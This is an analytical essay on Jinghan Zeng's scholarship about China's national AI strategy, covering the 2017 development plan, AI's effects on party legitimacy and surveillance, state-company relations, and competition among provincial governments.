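# Jinghan Zeng on China's AI strategy: local competition, security and party rule

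## Before 2020: China's AI plan and the ideas Zeng brought to it

Jinghan Zeng is a political scientist who studies how the Chinese Communist Party stays in power and how China makes policy. His work on artificial intelligence (AI) addresses both subjects. He argues that Beijing directs China's AI drive less closely than outsiders assume, that the leadership presents AI as a security matter partly to mobilise people at home, and that AI both strengthens and endangers the party's rule. He made these arguments in three journal articles in 2020 and 2021 and combined them in a short book in 2022.

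Zeng comes from mainland China and worked for the United Nations in New York before taking a doctorate at the University of Warwick in 2014. He spent 13 years in Britain, according to World Geostrategic Insights. He became a professor at Lancaster University, where he also ran the Confucius Institute, a Chinese-backed centre for language and culture. He moved to City University of Hong Kong in about 2025. He is the founding editor-in-chief of the journal *Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs*.

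### The 2017 plan

Zeng's work on AI often returns to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan from here on), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. It was the first national policy to treat AI as a strategy of its own. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, in *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, trace AI through earlier policies, including the "Internet Plus" guidelines and the "Made in China 2025" programme, both from 2015, and the five-year plan of March 2016. These policies treated AI as one useful technology among many. Also in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, four games to one. More than 280 million people in China watched, and two government insiders later called the match a "Sputnik moment".

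The State Council set out three steps and gave two minimum sums of money for each. The figures below come from the English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; lead the world in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
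| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The core industry means firms that make AI itself. Related industries are the much larger set of businesses that use AI or supply it, with targets from about seven to more than twelve times the core ones. The two are easy to confuse because one trillion yuan (roughly 147 billion dollars at the rate Roberts and colleagues used) is both the related target for 2020 and the core target for 2030. The starting point was low on either measure. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) compared the first core target with an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for the industry in 2017, so the State Council was asking for tenfold growth in about three years.

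The drafters gave several reasons for moving quickly. China's growth had slowed and they wanted a new engine for it. They described AI as a new focus of international competition and tied it to national security. They also hoped AI would improve public services in an ageing society and help maintain social stability by tracking the public's "group cognition and psychological changes". Growth, security and social control, all raised in the opening pages, later became themes of Zeng's work. The drafters also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

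The plan's principles differ on who should do the work. In one, Beijing praises the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings. Another, "Market-Dominant", leaves the choice of technical route to companies while the government plans, supports and regulates. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the plan works as a "highly incentivised 'wish list'", in which Beijing approves a long list of projects and expects private firms and local governments to choose among them with few specific instructions. Zeng later took a similar view, but Roberts and colleagues reached theirs independently of his articles on AI.

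China's State Council has since changed the kind of target it sets. In *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), its opinion on carrying out the "AI Plus" campaign, it called for new smart devices and AI agents to reach adoption rates above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. It also called for rapid growth in the core industry by 2027, but set no target in yuan.

### Legitimacy and digital control

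Zeng's first major subject was legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of the party's right to rule. In *The Chinese Communist Party's Capacity to Rule*, the doctoral thesis behind his 2015 book of the same name, Zeng (2014) disputed the common view that economic growth explains the party's survival. He accepted that growth matters a great deal, but argued that fast growth also brought corruption and inequality, which reduced support for the party. The party also achieved this growth with quasi-capitalist policies, although its constitution names communism as its ultimate goal. Zeng asked why a communist party is there at all if it is not going to deliver communism. He answered that the party has to keep reworking its ideology to persuade the public and hold its own elite together. He pointed to 1989, when divisions among the leaders over market reform hampered their response to mass protests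 and brought the party close to collapse.

Part of Zeng's evidence came from 125 Chinese scholarly articles on legitimacy from 2008 to 2012, which he analysed for *The Debate on Regime Legitimacy in China* (2014). In the thesis he reports that over 40 per cent of the writers saw some form of crisis or challenge, and that only 1 per cent rated the party's legitimacy as high. In the 2008 Asian Barometer Survey, by contrast, 74 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that their system of government, whatever its faults, was still the best for the country. Both results can be right, because people who choose to write about legitimacy probably tend to think there is a problem with it. Zeng also found that the writers' worries and remedies varied with where they worked and who funded them. The articles are therefore poor evidence of what the public thinks, but better evidence that people close to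 the party-state (the party and the government it runs) do not regard growth as enough for legitimacy, which is the point Zeng needed later.

In *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, Zeng (2020) named three sources of the party's legitimacy: economic growth, social stability and ideology. In his thesis, he had listed ideology, performance and procedure, with stability as one kind of performance. The later list is simpler and easier to apply to a technology, but it leaves out procedure, which in the thesis included the orderly handover of power between leaders.

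Between the two, Zeng published an article on digital control, *China's date with big data* (2016). It described a government moving towards what he called "Big Brother 2.0", in which the authorities use large-scale data to win people over as well as to coerce them. Other scholars had mostly asked whether digital technology shifts power between the state and society, but Zeng examined its effects within the state. He warned that massive data may rearrange power among the state's own parts, and that a government could weaken itself by embracing it. The 2020 article on AI has the same two-sided structure and cites this earlier one repeatedly.

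Zeng had also already worked with the idea of securitization, in which leaders present an issue as a grave threat and an audience accepts that claim, which justifies unusual measures. He and Jonna Nyman wrote *Securitization in Chinese climate and energy politics* (2016), and he applied the idea to AI in 2021.

### Slogans and competing provinces

The argument that Beijing does not closely direct the AI drive comes instead from Zeng's work on foreign policy. It starts from a long-standing view of Chinese government that scholars call fragmented authoritarianism. In this view, power is divided between Beijing and the provinces, cities, towns and villages below it, each with its own responsibilities, and among central agencies whose duties overlap and sometimes compete. These bodies bargain over policy and adapt it to suit their own interests.

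A good example is the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of infrastructure and trade links that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2013. Zeng (2019), in *Narrating China's Belt and Road Initiative*, describes how the provinces responded. The central government took about a year and a half to issue guidelines, and the provinces used the time to lobby, since a place in a national project usually brings financial support and tax relief. Shaanxi and Henan each claimed to be the starting point of the ancient Silk Road. Provinces with weaker historical claims invented new categories, such as a "porcelain origination point".

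Jiangsu, a wealthy province on the east coast, had good reason to expect a large part. The national planning agency had invited it to an early symposium with 14 other provinces, and in December 2014 Xi called Jiangsu the "intersection point" of the land and sea routes. Its governor was giving a speech on the province's contribution two hours before the guidelines came out on 28 March 2015. The guidelines highlighted 18 provinces but mentioned neither Jiangsu nor any of its cities.

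Jiangsu's officials did not go along with the guidelines. The next day a newspaper group in Lianyungang, the province's main hope as a Belt and Road port, ran an article explaining why the city still mattered. A scholar at the provincial academy of social science argued that the city still had a place in the initiative because the guidelines named a land corridor across Eurasia, and at least four other national documents called Lianyungang its eastern end. Provincial leaders quoted Xi's remark as an authority separate from the guidelines. Lianyungang hardly changed its own plan for the initiative.

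Zeng takes this as an open challenge to the authority of the central agencies, and censors left the complaints online, which supports his reading. But he also calls Jiangsu the extreme case, and three other provinces that went unmentioned responded more quietly. And the central agencies had still decided which provinces to include. The episode is strong evidence that a local state (any government below the central one) can continue its own projects in the name of national policy, but weaker evidence about Beijing's leverage. That would depend on how much money and support Jiangsu lost by being left out.

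In *Understanding China's Belt and Road Initiative*, Lee Jones and Zeng (2019) call the initiative as a whole an "extremely loose, indeterminate scheme" driven by competing domestic interests, rejecting the common description of it as a grand strategy. In a passage that appears in The Scholar's Stage's *The Utterly Dysfunctional Belt and Road*, they add that some actors ignore central guidelines. They say open defiance is uncommon, but point to many documented cases in which state-owned firms, local governments and even security forces acted abroad without approval or broke national rules.

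In *Slogan Politics* (2020), Zeng turned these findings into a general account of policy slogans. He defines a slogan as a broad, deliberately vague phrase from the central leadership that lower-level actors interpret to suit their own aims. Leaders use slogans for four purposes: to declare their intentions, to assert power and test loyalty by seeing who repeats the phrase, to supply material for propaganda, and to call on scholars and officials to work out what the policy should be. Vagueness helps with all four because more people can support a phrase they are free to interpret, but it also means the leadership loses control of the meaning. In one of Zeng's examples, Beijing wanted to use the phrase "core interests" to tell foreigners where it would not compromise, but China's forestry sector tried to have a scheme for retiring farmland recognised as a core interest.

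In the 2020 article, Zeng writes that "to develop AI" has become a "broad policy slogan", open to interpretation. Comparing it with the Belt and Road needs some care, because Xi launched that initiative with no blueprint, whereas the State Council launched its AI strategy with a long text, three deadlines and six sums of money. Zeng and Jones had defined a grand strategy by its long-term vision, its wholehearted commitment of state resources and its clear priorities. The 2017 plan has the long-term vision. If the slogan label fits, it must be because the plan falls short on the other two, covering so much that almost any project qualifies and leaving much of the choosing and the work to others. Whether that happened depends on what local governments did after 2017, which the plan's wording cannot show. Zeng also allowed, in *Slogan Politics*, that Beijing might later centralise the Belt and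 Road and give it defined priorities. A policy that is a slogan at one time may therefore not remain one, and this applies to AI too.

### The 2022 book

Zeng's *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* (2022) is a 125-page book with a short introduction, three substantive chapters and a short conclusion. Each substantive chapter matches an article he had already published. The chapter on AI and authoritarian governance matches the 2020 article in *International Affairs*, the one on securitization matches an autumn 2021 article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, and the one on whether China's AI politics run from the top down or the bottom up matches a May 2021 article in *Global Policy*. The book's main contribution seems to be putting the three side by side. It argues that China's approach to AI is "sophisticated and multifaceted" and has brought the country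 considerable benefits and considerable problems. This thesis is so broad that it is hard to disagree with, and the testable claims are in the individual chapters.

Reviewers welcomed Zeng's book *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*. Theo Westphal and Ruoxi Wang (2023), in *International Affairs*, credited him with closing a gap between scholars of international relations and specialists on China. Rogier Creemers (2023), who had helped translate the 2017 plan into English, reviewed the book for *The China Quarterly*. He called it a pioneering contribution and judged that it succeeds in its aim of giving later researchers a set of basic parameters and paradoxes to work with. He also warned that it contains no thorough discussion of the technology and no detailed case studies of AI in use. He thought this left open the large question of whether AI was technically capable of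 what China's leaders expected of it.

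## 2020: AI, society, companies and the party's hold on power

In his 2020 article, Zeng asked whether AI would strengthen the party's rule. Scholars had already given opposite answers to the same question about the internet. After the Arab Spring of the early 2010s, many expected social media to help bring down authoritarian governments. When most of those uprisings failed, others argued that the internet had mainly given such governments better tools for censorship and propaganda. Zeng took neither side. He accepted that AI was making the Chinese state more capable, but argued that a more capable state could still lose public support, and that AI might contribute to the loss.

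### What the government uses AI for

Some of the uses he describes are routine office work. In 2017 the city of Guangzhou introduced a system that checks applicants' identity by facial recognition and accepts electronic signatures. The time needed to register a business fell from three days to ten minutes. In Zhejiang, the provincial government has worked with the technology company Alibaba since 2018 on a platform for residents' questions and complaints. Zeng sees local governments competing to be pioneers of "intelligent government".

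Police also use AI to look for missing children. Software ages a childhood photograph to estimate what the child looks like now, then compares the result with photographs in a database. According to Chinese press reports cited by Zeng, the software makes 100,000 comparisons a second with 99.9 per cent accuracy and has helped thousands of families. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret. If it meant one error per thousand comparisons, the software would make a hundred errors a second, and people would still have to check the matches.

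In a more ambitious project, police were working with AI companies on a system to estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime. It would use facial recognition and the way people walk to track their movements, including visits to shops that sell kitchen knives, and warn the police about anyone who looked highly suspicious. Zeng writes that "Minority Report-style policing", named after the film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, is becoming a reality. But he relies on a single 2017 news report, which described a system still in development and quoted a hopeful vice-minister of science, so it is not evidence that the predictions were accurate.

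His most original example is about divisions within the state. China has the world's largest network of surveillance cameras, with about one public camera for every 4.1 people in 2018 by one estimate. But many separate departments, public institutions and social organisations installed the cameras. Dozens of cameras with different owners may cover the same street and record in incompatible formats, and the owners are reluctant to share their footage. The network is therefore less powerful than its size suggests. Some cities have used AI to join thousands of cameras into one system, and Zeng thinks this could release the network's "hidden potential".

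Even if software can handle incompatible formats, a department will hand over its footage only if a senior official insists or the department gains something. Zeng partly recognises this when he writes that AI projects also make officials more aware of the need to coordinate, but he does not show that departments then shared more. The fragmented authoritarianism he describes elsewhere is a reason to doubt that they would.

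### Public opinion and privacy

Zeng gives several reasons why the state can do all this with little opposition. China has no legislature strong enough to check what the security services spend. A 2015 national security law gives them full access to relevant data, and legal resistance to surveillance programmes is, in his words, "virtually none". In the United States, cities including San Francisco and Boston had banned their police and other agencies from using facial recognition. The Chinese state also shapes what people hear about AI. The 2017 plan called for officials to guide public opinion on AI, and state media often report on its use to find children and catch criminals.

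The pandemic seemed to support his view. Tencent and Alibaba introduced a "health code" app that rated each user green, yellow or red by their risk of infection and shared data with the police. Nearly a billion people used it, and for a time they needed a green code to enter offices, public transport and their own residential compounds. Ben Horton of Chatham House, a British think tank, interviewed Zeng a few months later for *Can China become the AI superpower?* (2021). Zeng told him that people in China had been far more positive about contact tracing than people in Britain, and that those who worried about privacy blamed companies rather than the government.

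This is hard to verify. Zeng cites no survey of attitudes to surveillance, and his reference for low resistance is his own 2016 article on big data. When censors remove criticism of the state, most of the complaints an observer can see will be about companies, whatever people think in private.

Later legislation fits Zeng's account fairly well. A general privacy law, in force since November 2021, covers both companies and state bodies, but lets state bodies handle personal data without consent where their legal duties require it. Rules on facial recognition followed in June 2025. According to Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing’s digital rule*, they focus on commercial use in public places, such as hotel check-ins and the gates of housing compounds, and public complaints reportedly prompted them. Organisations that hold the facial data of at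 least 100,000 people must register with the authorities, and 69 in Beijing had begun to do so. The public therefore has some influence here, more than Zeng's phrase "weak civil awareness" suggests. But the police ministry was one of the two bodies that wrote the rules, which mainly target private users.

The rules also leave AI developers a good deal of freedom. The law firm Hunton explains in *China Releases New Rules Regarding the Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) that they do not apply to research or to training algorithms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a loophole in the introduction to its translation, *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*. Zeng had written that the main barriers to Chinese AI were technological, not legal. This is no longer quite true for companies that sell facial recognition to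 hotels, but the law still seems to be a minor obstacle for companies that train it.

The history of the health codes fits Zeng's claim less well. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them protesting about frozen savings. The national outcry this time was against officials, not companies, and the city punished five officials. People had accepted the codes as protection against a virus, but not as a way to stop a protest. Zeng's claim may hold for surveillance that people think benefits them, but that does not mean they will tolerate any use of it.

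### How far companies cooperate

Most of China's leading AI companies are private, and many have foreign investors. Zeng argues that the state gets their full cooperation anyway. The party has committees inside most of them, which give it a regular way to influence their daily work. Companies also compete for official roles. In 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose a "national AI team" and gave each member a field to lead: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and voice technology for iFlytek. It later added ten more firms, including Huawei, Xiaomi and the online retailer JD.com. Many start-ups help the state build surveillance systems, and in 2019 the Trump administration put several of them on a sanctions list for their part in the surveillance of the western region of Xinjiang.

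Zeng contrasts Chinese companies with Apple, which openly refused in 2016 to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. He thinks a Chinese company is unlikely to do the same, because neither the law nor public opinion would side with it and the consequences of refusing would be "unbearable". He is probably right about direct demands from the security services, but this doesn't show how much data companies hand over when nobody is investigating a particular suspect.

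In his review of the 2022 book, Creemers pointed out that private companies generate and hold the vast majority of the data on Chinese citizens that AI could use, and that the central authorities had found it very difficult to get access. This is consistent with the Apple comparison, because a company that would never refuse the police one person's records may still delay when a ministry asks for its whole database, one of its most valuable assets.

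Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, reach a similar view from company constitutions, contracts and policy documents. They find that the state typically holds only a minority stake in AI firms. It influences strategy through board seats and special shares, while the founders often still run the business. Local governments mostly use subsidies and tax breaks to attract companies, and companies can choose where to locate. Firms also help write the rules they will follow. For example, the government has invited iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei to join the committee that drafts national AI standards. "Full cooperation" therefore seems too strong, because companies can bargain with the officials who need them, even though they cannot openly oppose the party.

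### Whether data is still China's advantage

Zeng takes the claim that data is China's great advantage from Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and author. Lee argued that once a country has enough computing power and engineering talent, the amount of data decides how good its algorithms are. China had 854 million internet users in 2019, compared with 312 million in the United States. Zeng repeats Lee's description of China as the "Saudi Arabia of data" and adds that weak privacy protection and a large security sector let China make more use of its data.

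The economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested part of this in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, which examines whether police data helps a company make better products for ordinary customers. They matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and counted the software products that these firms registered. They compared firms whose first government contracts all came from public security agencies, but in places with different numbers of cameras. Comparing firms with and without police contracts would have been misleading, because a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. They classed a contract as data-rich if the area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and as data-scarce if it had fewer.

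In the three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2 per cent on their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government use. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it less likely that firms already growing faster had won the data-rich ones. But the economists inferred access to police data from the number of cameras, and did not observe any company receiving or using the data.

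Cheng and Lim doubt that the companies could use the data in this way. They read a contract under which Yitu, a member of the national team, supplied facial recognition to railway police in Nanjing. Yitu had to return all the data, delete its copies and hand over any source code written for the project. Huawei accepted similar terms in a 2024 contract for cloud services in Sichuan, with a penalty of 30 per cent of the contract's value if it failed to return or destroy the data. In their view, government contracts lead to innovation because the government pays companies to adapt their products to difficult tasks. For training, companies can use public data, data they already own, or computer-generated (synthetic) data.

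That would explain why companies produce more software after police contracts in general. It explains less well why contracts in places with more cameras have a larger effect, unless police there also ask for more demanding products. When Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman accounted for this possibility using the contract's tasks, its value and the size of the local economy, their result changed little. Cheng and Lim describe only a few contracts out of many thousands, and a contract shows what a company promised, which may differ from what it did. They found no conclusive evidence of informal sharing but do not rule it out. A company that deletes police footage may also keep what it learned about handling footage on that scale. The link between surveillance and commercial innovation therefore looks real but modest, and nobody has shown exactly how it works.

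The two sides also disagree about who has the data. Beraja and his co-authors quote Li Keqiang, then China's premier, as saying in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80 per cent of the data in China. Creemers gives nearly the opposite picture. They may be counting different things, since Li referred to all data and Creemers to data about citizens that is useful for AI. The government holds most street video, while companies hold most records of what people buy, watch and write. An advantage in facial recognition would come from street video and might not extend to other types of AI.

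Lee's argument does not seem to extend to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents. According to Cheng and Lim, the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its models on web data and other datasets that are public. Foreign competitors can collect much the same material, so China's large population gives DeepSeek no obvious lead. Lee also assumed that computing power had passed the necessary threshold. That threshold has kept rising, and American controls on advanced chips have made computing power scarce for Chinese companies in particular.

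Censorship may reduce the advantage further. In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa and colleagues (2021) thought that China's chances of overtaking the United States would depend on whether the benefit of more data outweighed the harm that censorship and surveillance do to creativity. Data was a reasonable explanation of China's strength in facial recognition when Zeng wrote, but it is a poor guide to who leads in AI now.

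### Why surveillance is not enough

Zeng's central argument is that no surveillance system, however powerful, can guarantee the party's survival. AI's effects on growth, stability and ideology, the sources of the party's legitimacy, matter more.

He offers little evidence that surveillance works even for its intended purpose, but later research has supplied some. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 and compared them with police purchases of facial recognition. Local police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest in their area. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Because something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both, the economists also looked only at unrest they could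 predict from the weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

They found that weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect in areas where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no such difference, so the effect probably wasn't just due to these areas being richer or more modern. Two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, the companies had produced 48.6 per cent more software.

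These findings support the first half of Zeng's argument, that AI strengthens the security services, and do not contradict the second half. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least not yet. They also studied local and mostly short-lived unrest, so their results provide little evidence of how well the same tools would work during a long recession or after millions of job losses.

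Zeng treats growth as the policy's main aim and its most important test, but he told Horton that the Chinese method of mobilising everyone behind ambitious targets could waste a great deal of money. He also says that because growth comes first, companies and local governments carry out most of the policy, and competition with the United States often matters little to them.

AI could hurt the party by making society less stable. Zeng cites an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, that up to 100 million Chinese workers may have to change occupation by 2030. He sets this beside a worldwide total of 400 to 800 million and writes that most of these people will be Chinese, but 100 million is at most a quarter of that total. The estimate also does not by itself support his warning of "massive unemployment", because 100 million is the upper figure and many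 of the workers who have to change occupation could find new work.

Zeng is more convincing on who would lose their jobs. He quotes Gao Qiqi, a Chinese political scientist, who argued in 2017 that AI would affect highly educated office workers as well as peasants and factory workers, and that governments have little experience of unemployment among the highly educated. Language models can now do a good deal of office work, so Gao's forecast looks better now than it did then. In early 2021 Zeng complained that very little thought had gone into the matter. China's State Council has since begun to take it seriously, and in its "AI Plus" opinion of 2025 it called for assessments of the risk to employment and for steering innovation towards uses that create jobs. But in the same document it called for the rapid adoption of AI across the economy, so the conflict Zeng identified between growth and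 stability remains.

The argument about ideology is the most speculative. Zeng writes that central planning failed because people had little reason to work hard and planners could not process information as fast as a market. He suggests that AI might one day remove both problems. Machines could produce enough for everyone, and a superintelligent system could predict what the market would do and plan ahead of it. The party could then deliver growth without the quasi-capitalist policies that conflict with its stated goal. He quotes Richard Liu, the founder of JD.com, who said in 2017 that communism could arrive "in our generation", with robots doing the work, the government sharing out the wealth and all companies under state ownership.

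Zeng calls this future "very remote", since in 2020 nobody had built an AI with general human abilities, let alone a superintelligent one. General AI looks closer now, but even a more intelligent planner would need to know what people want and what things cost to make. Markets produce much of that information through prices, so a planner that replaced the market would have to get it some other way.

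Zeng makes a smaller claim that does not depend on future technology. Talk of communism and central planning had come to sound dated in China, and he thinks linking these ideas with AI makes them sound more reasonable, which helps the party's propaganda. His evidence is an opinion article in the party newspaper *Global Times* that welcomed the discussion as a chance to win public support for communism. The article shows that some people in the official media saw an opportunity, but not that the discussion changed anyone's mind. Liu's remarks also caused controversy, partly because many people were already worried about the shrinking role of private business. If such talk frightens entrepreneurs, the party's ideological gain may come with slower economic growth.

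## 2021: Local governments and the national AI strategy

By the end of the 2010s, many Western writers were describing China's AI drive as a single national effort run from Beijing. Amy Webb, an American futurist, thought it served a concerted plan for "a new world order led by President Xi" and contrasted China with the market-driven United States. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, asked in 2019 whether China was beating America to AI supremacy. A report for the US Congress that year said most analysts thought China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" gave it a distinct advantage.

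Zeng (2020) rejected these views in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in *Global Policy* in May 2021. He argued that local governments and private companies drive Chinese AI for economic gain, with little awareness of geopolitics. He described the 2017 plan as an upgrade of projects they had already started. He concluded that foreign analysts had exaggerated both Beijing's power to coordinate the country and the threat from Chinese AI.

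Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, had said much of this three years earlier. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) listed the "top-down and monolithic" picture among four common myths. He also pointed out that local governments and companies were planning for AI before the State Council was. Tianjin, for example, announced a five-billion-dollar AI fund a month before the 2017 plan came out. Zeng credits him repeatedly. Zeng added an explanation of why local governments behave this way, figures for their plans and targets, and the stronger claim that the policy came from the bottom up. Ding did not go that far, and traced important parts of the 2017 plan to earlier science and technology plans.

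Some of the analysts Zeng criticised also knew that local governments mattered. He quotes two researchers at MERICS, a German think tank, as an example of the top-down view, but the title of their article begins "Local governments power up". Gregory Allen, whom Zeng also criticised, reported for CNAS (2019), an American think tank, that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan to AI. These analysts disagreed with Zeng about whether local governments were carrying out Beijing's strategy or using it for their own ends.

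### Chinese-style federalism

Zeng's explanation starts with the market reforms of the late 1970s, when Beijing made local governments mainly responsible for growth in their own areas and gave them considerable freedom over how to achieve it. Political scientists call this "federalism, Chinese style", although it has no popular elections or separation of powers. The system gives provinces equally strong reasons to promote a new industry and to take companies and skilled workers from their neighbours. After 2017 the provinces offered much the same tax breaks, cheap premises and subsidies to the same AI firms. In 2018 at least eight provinces and cities held large AI conferences and competed to attract the same few internet bosses, such as Jack Ma of Alibaba.

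Local governments also try out policies that Beijing may later adopt. Wuxi, for example, tried to attract Chinese entrepreneurs back from abroad to build businesses there. Other cities copied the scheme, and the central government eventually turned it into a national talent policy. Sebastian Heilmann, a political scientist whom Zeng quotes, noted that this method carries little risk for Beijing, since local governments bear the cost of an experiment and take the blame if it fails.

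The word "federalism" can mislead, however, because Beijing still has great influence over the careers of local leaders. According to "National Orchestration and Provincial Competition", a 2026 essay in *American Affairs*, provincial and city officials win promotion by delivering visible results in sectors that Beijing has marked as strategic. Competition between provinces may therefore be a way for Beijing to carry out its policies, and is not in itself evidence that Beijing has lost control.

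Zeng also argues that the central government is too divided to give clear orders. The national planning agency, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator all wanted to run AI policy. The State Council placed the office for carrying out the 2017 plan inside the science ministry, and one analyst saw the plan as that ministry's bid for power. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) name the science ministry as the key agency only until early 2020. The internet regulator then led until late 2022, when the planning agency joined it.

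But these changes followed the leadership's own priorities, which moved from growth to control of online content and then back towards growth. The rivalry does not seem to have stopped the leaders from changing direction. The four bodies also worked together in May 2016 to issue a three-year AI plan.

### Whether the provinces moved first

Zeng's main evidence for a bottom-up process is a count by Yiou, a Chinese research firm. Ten provinces issued 11 AI plans in 2015, and seven issued nine in 2016. Some did so in both years, so 14 provinces had issued 20 plans before the State Council issued its own. All 14 published further plans from 2017 onward. Zeng says many of these were old plans under a new label, which let local officials seek central support for what they were already doing.

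These provinces acted before the 2017 plan, but the count doesn't show that they acted before Beijing. Premier Li Keqiang proposed "Internet Plus" in March 2015, according to ECFR's *The China dream goes digital*, and the State Council issued guidelines for it that July. Internet Plus was the first long-term central plan to name AI, as one of 11 areas for growth, according to Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*. The four agencies wrote their joint 2016 plan to implement those guidelines, according to its opening lines in CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Many of the 20 provincial plans may also have been responses to Internet Plus. Zeng gives no months for the 2015 plans, so it is unclear how many came before Internet Plus.

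It is also doubtful how many of the plans were about AI. The only one Zeng names is Guangdong's, from February 2016, which was about "intelligent manufacturing". The State Council had launched Made in China 2025, its own programme for upgrading factories, nine months earlier. Zeng adds that some provincial plans go back to 2009, and that many came before 2012, when Beijing introduced a policy on the internet of things (everyday objects and machines connected to a network). These dates would put the provinces well ahead of Beijing, but only if "AI plan" is defined very broadly. Beijing could also claim early plans under a broad definition, since Khanal and colleagues trace Chinese AI policy back to 1956.

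Even if the provinces had clearly acted first, that would not show that Beijing had copied them. Zeng traces one idea from the city of Wuxi to its rivals and then to the central government, but he does not do the same for AI. For example, he does not name a measure in the 2017 plan that its drafters took from a province. There is better evidence that ideas reached the plan through scientists at the national level. Ding describes a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering called "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", which the government added to its list of national megaprojects in February 2017, five months before the plan.

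In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Ding writes that the plan spurred more than 20 provinces to issue at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018, although many local governments had started earlier.

In his review of the 2022 book, Creemers found this part of Zeng's argument convincing, but thought Zeng was too inclined to treat top-down and bottom-up policymaking as alternatives. He wrote that large Chinese policies often develop through "call and response" between the centre and the localities. The dates fit this description well, since provinces wrote plans after Beijing promoted Internet Plus in 2015 and wrote more after it raised its ambitions in 2017. Local initiative clearly mattered, but the evidence does not show that the policy began with local governments.

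### Targets, subsidies and results

Zeng's account of what local governments did with the national plan is better supported. The State Council wanted a core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020. Zeng collected the targets that 11 of China's 31 provincial-level governments had set for the same industry.

| Government | Target for core AI industry (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | 100 |
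| Beijing, Guangdong, Sichuan, Zhejiang | 50 each |
| Anhui | 15 |
| Hunan | 10 |
| Liaoning | 6 |
| Jilin, Heilongjiang | 5 each |
| Guangxi | 3 |
| **Total of the 11** | **344** |
| **National target** | **150** |

Shanghai and Sichuan alone would have met the national target. Hunan's figure was for 2021 and Zhejiang's for 2022, as Zeng notes, but the total without them is still 284 billion yuan, nearly twice the State Council's target. Ten provinces' targets for related industries added up to 2 trillion yuan, against a national target of 1 trillion. Khanal and colleagues counted 432 billion yuan in core industry targets from 13 provinces, partly by working backwards from targets for later years. They also found that Shanghai's plan refers to "important" AI industry, not "core", so its target, the largest in the table, may not be fully comparable with the others.

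Zeng calls the provincial targets unrealistic. One estimate put the country's core AI industry at only 57 billion yuan in 2019, a little over half of what Shanghai alone had promised for the following year. The totals strongly suggest that nobody in Beijing had divided the national target among the provinces. They are weaker evidence of whose aims the provinces were serving. The State Council had set a minimum, and officials who wanted to please it had good reason to promise more, so inflated targets could come from enthusiasm for the national policy as easily as from indifference to it.

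Companies also wanted the money. Zeng cites a 2018 report by the consulting firm Deloitte, according to which "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to obtain subsidies. This cannot be a careful count, because a fake share of 90 per cent would leave ten times as many genuine companies as one of 99 per cent. But the abuse is easy to believe, because nobody had a clear definition of an AI company and officials with ambitious targets had little reason to reject applicants.

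Zeng says he drew on fieldwork in China, but the interviews add little. He quotes two interview passages, both dated 26 March 2020 and apparently from the same university-based AI expert. He quotes no provincial official or company manager, so his account of their motives rests on documents and other people's research. In a footnote, he reports the expert's shrewd remark that there was no need to make a fuss about the targets, because the value of the AI industry was "all up to how you calculate".

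The industry ministry estimated China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026). Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) put the number of AI companies at over 6,200. The ministry's estimate is three times the State Council's 2025 target of 400 billion yuan and already above its 2030 target. It also exceeds the 704 billion yuan that eight provinces had together promised for 2025, by Khanal and colleagues' count. If the ministry is right, the targets that looked inflated in 2020 were too low.

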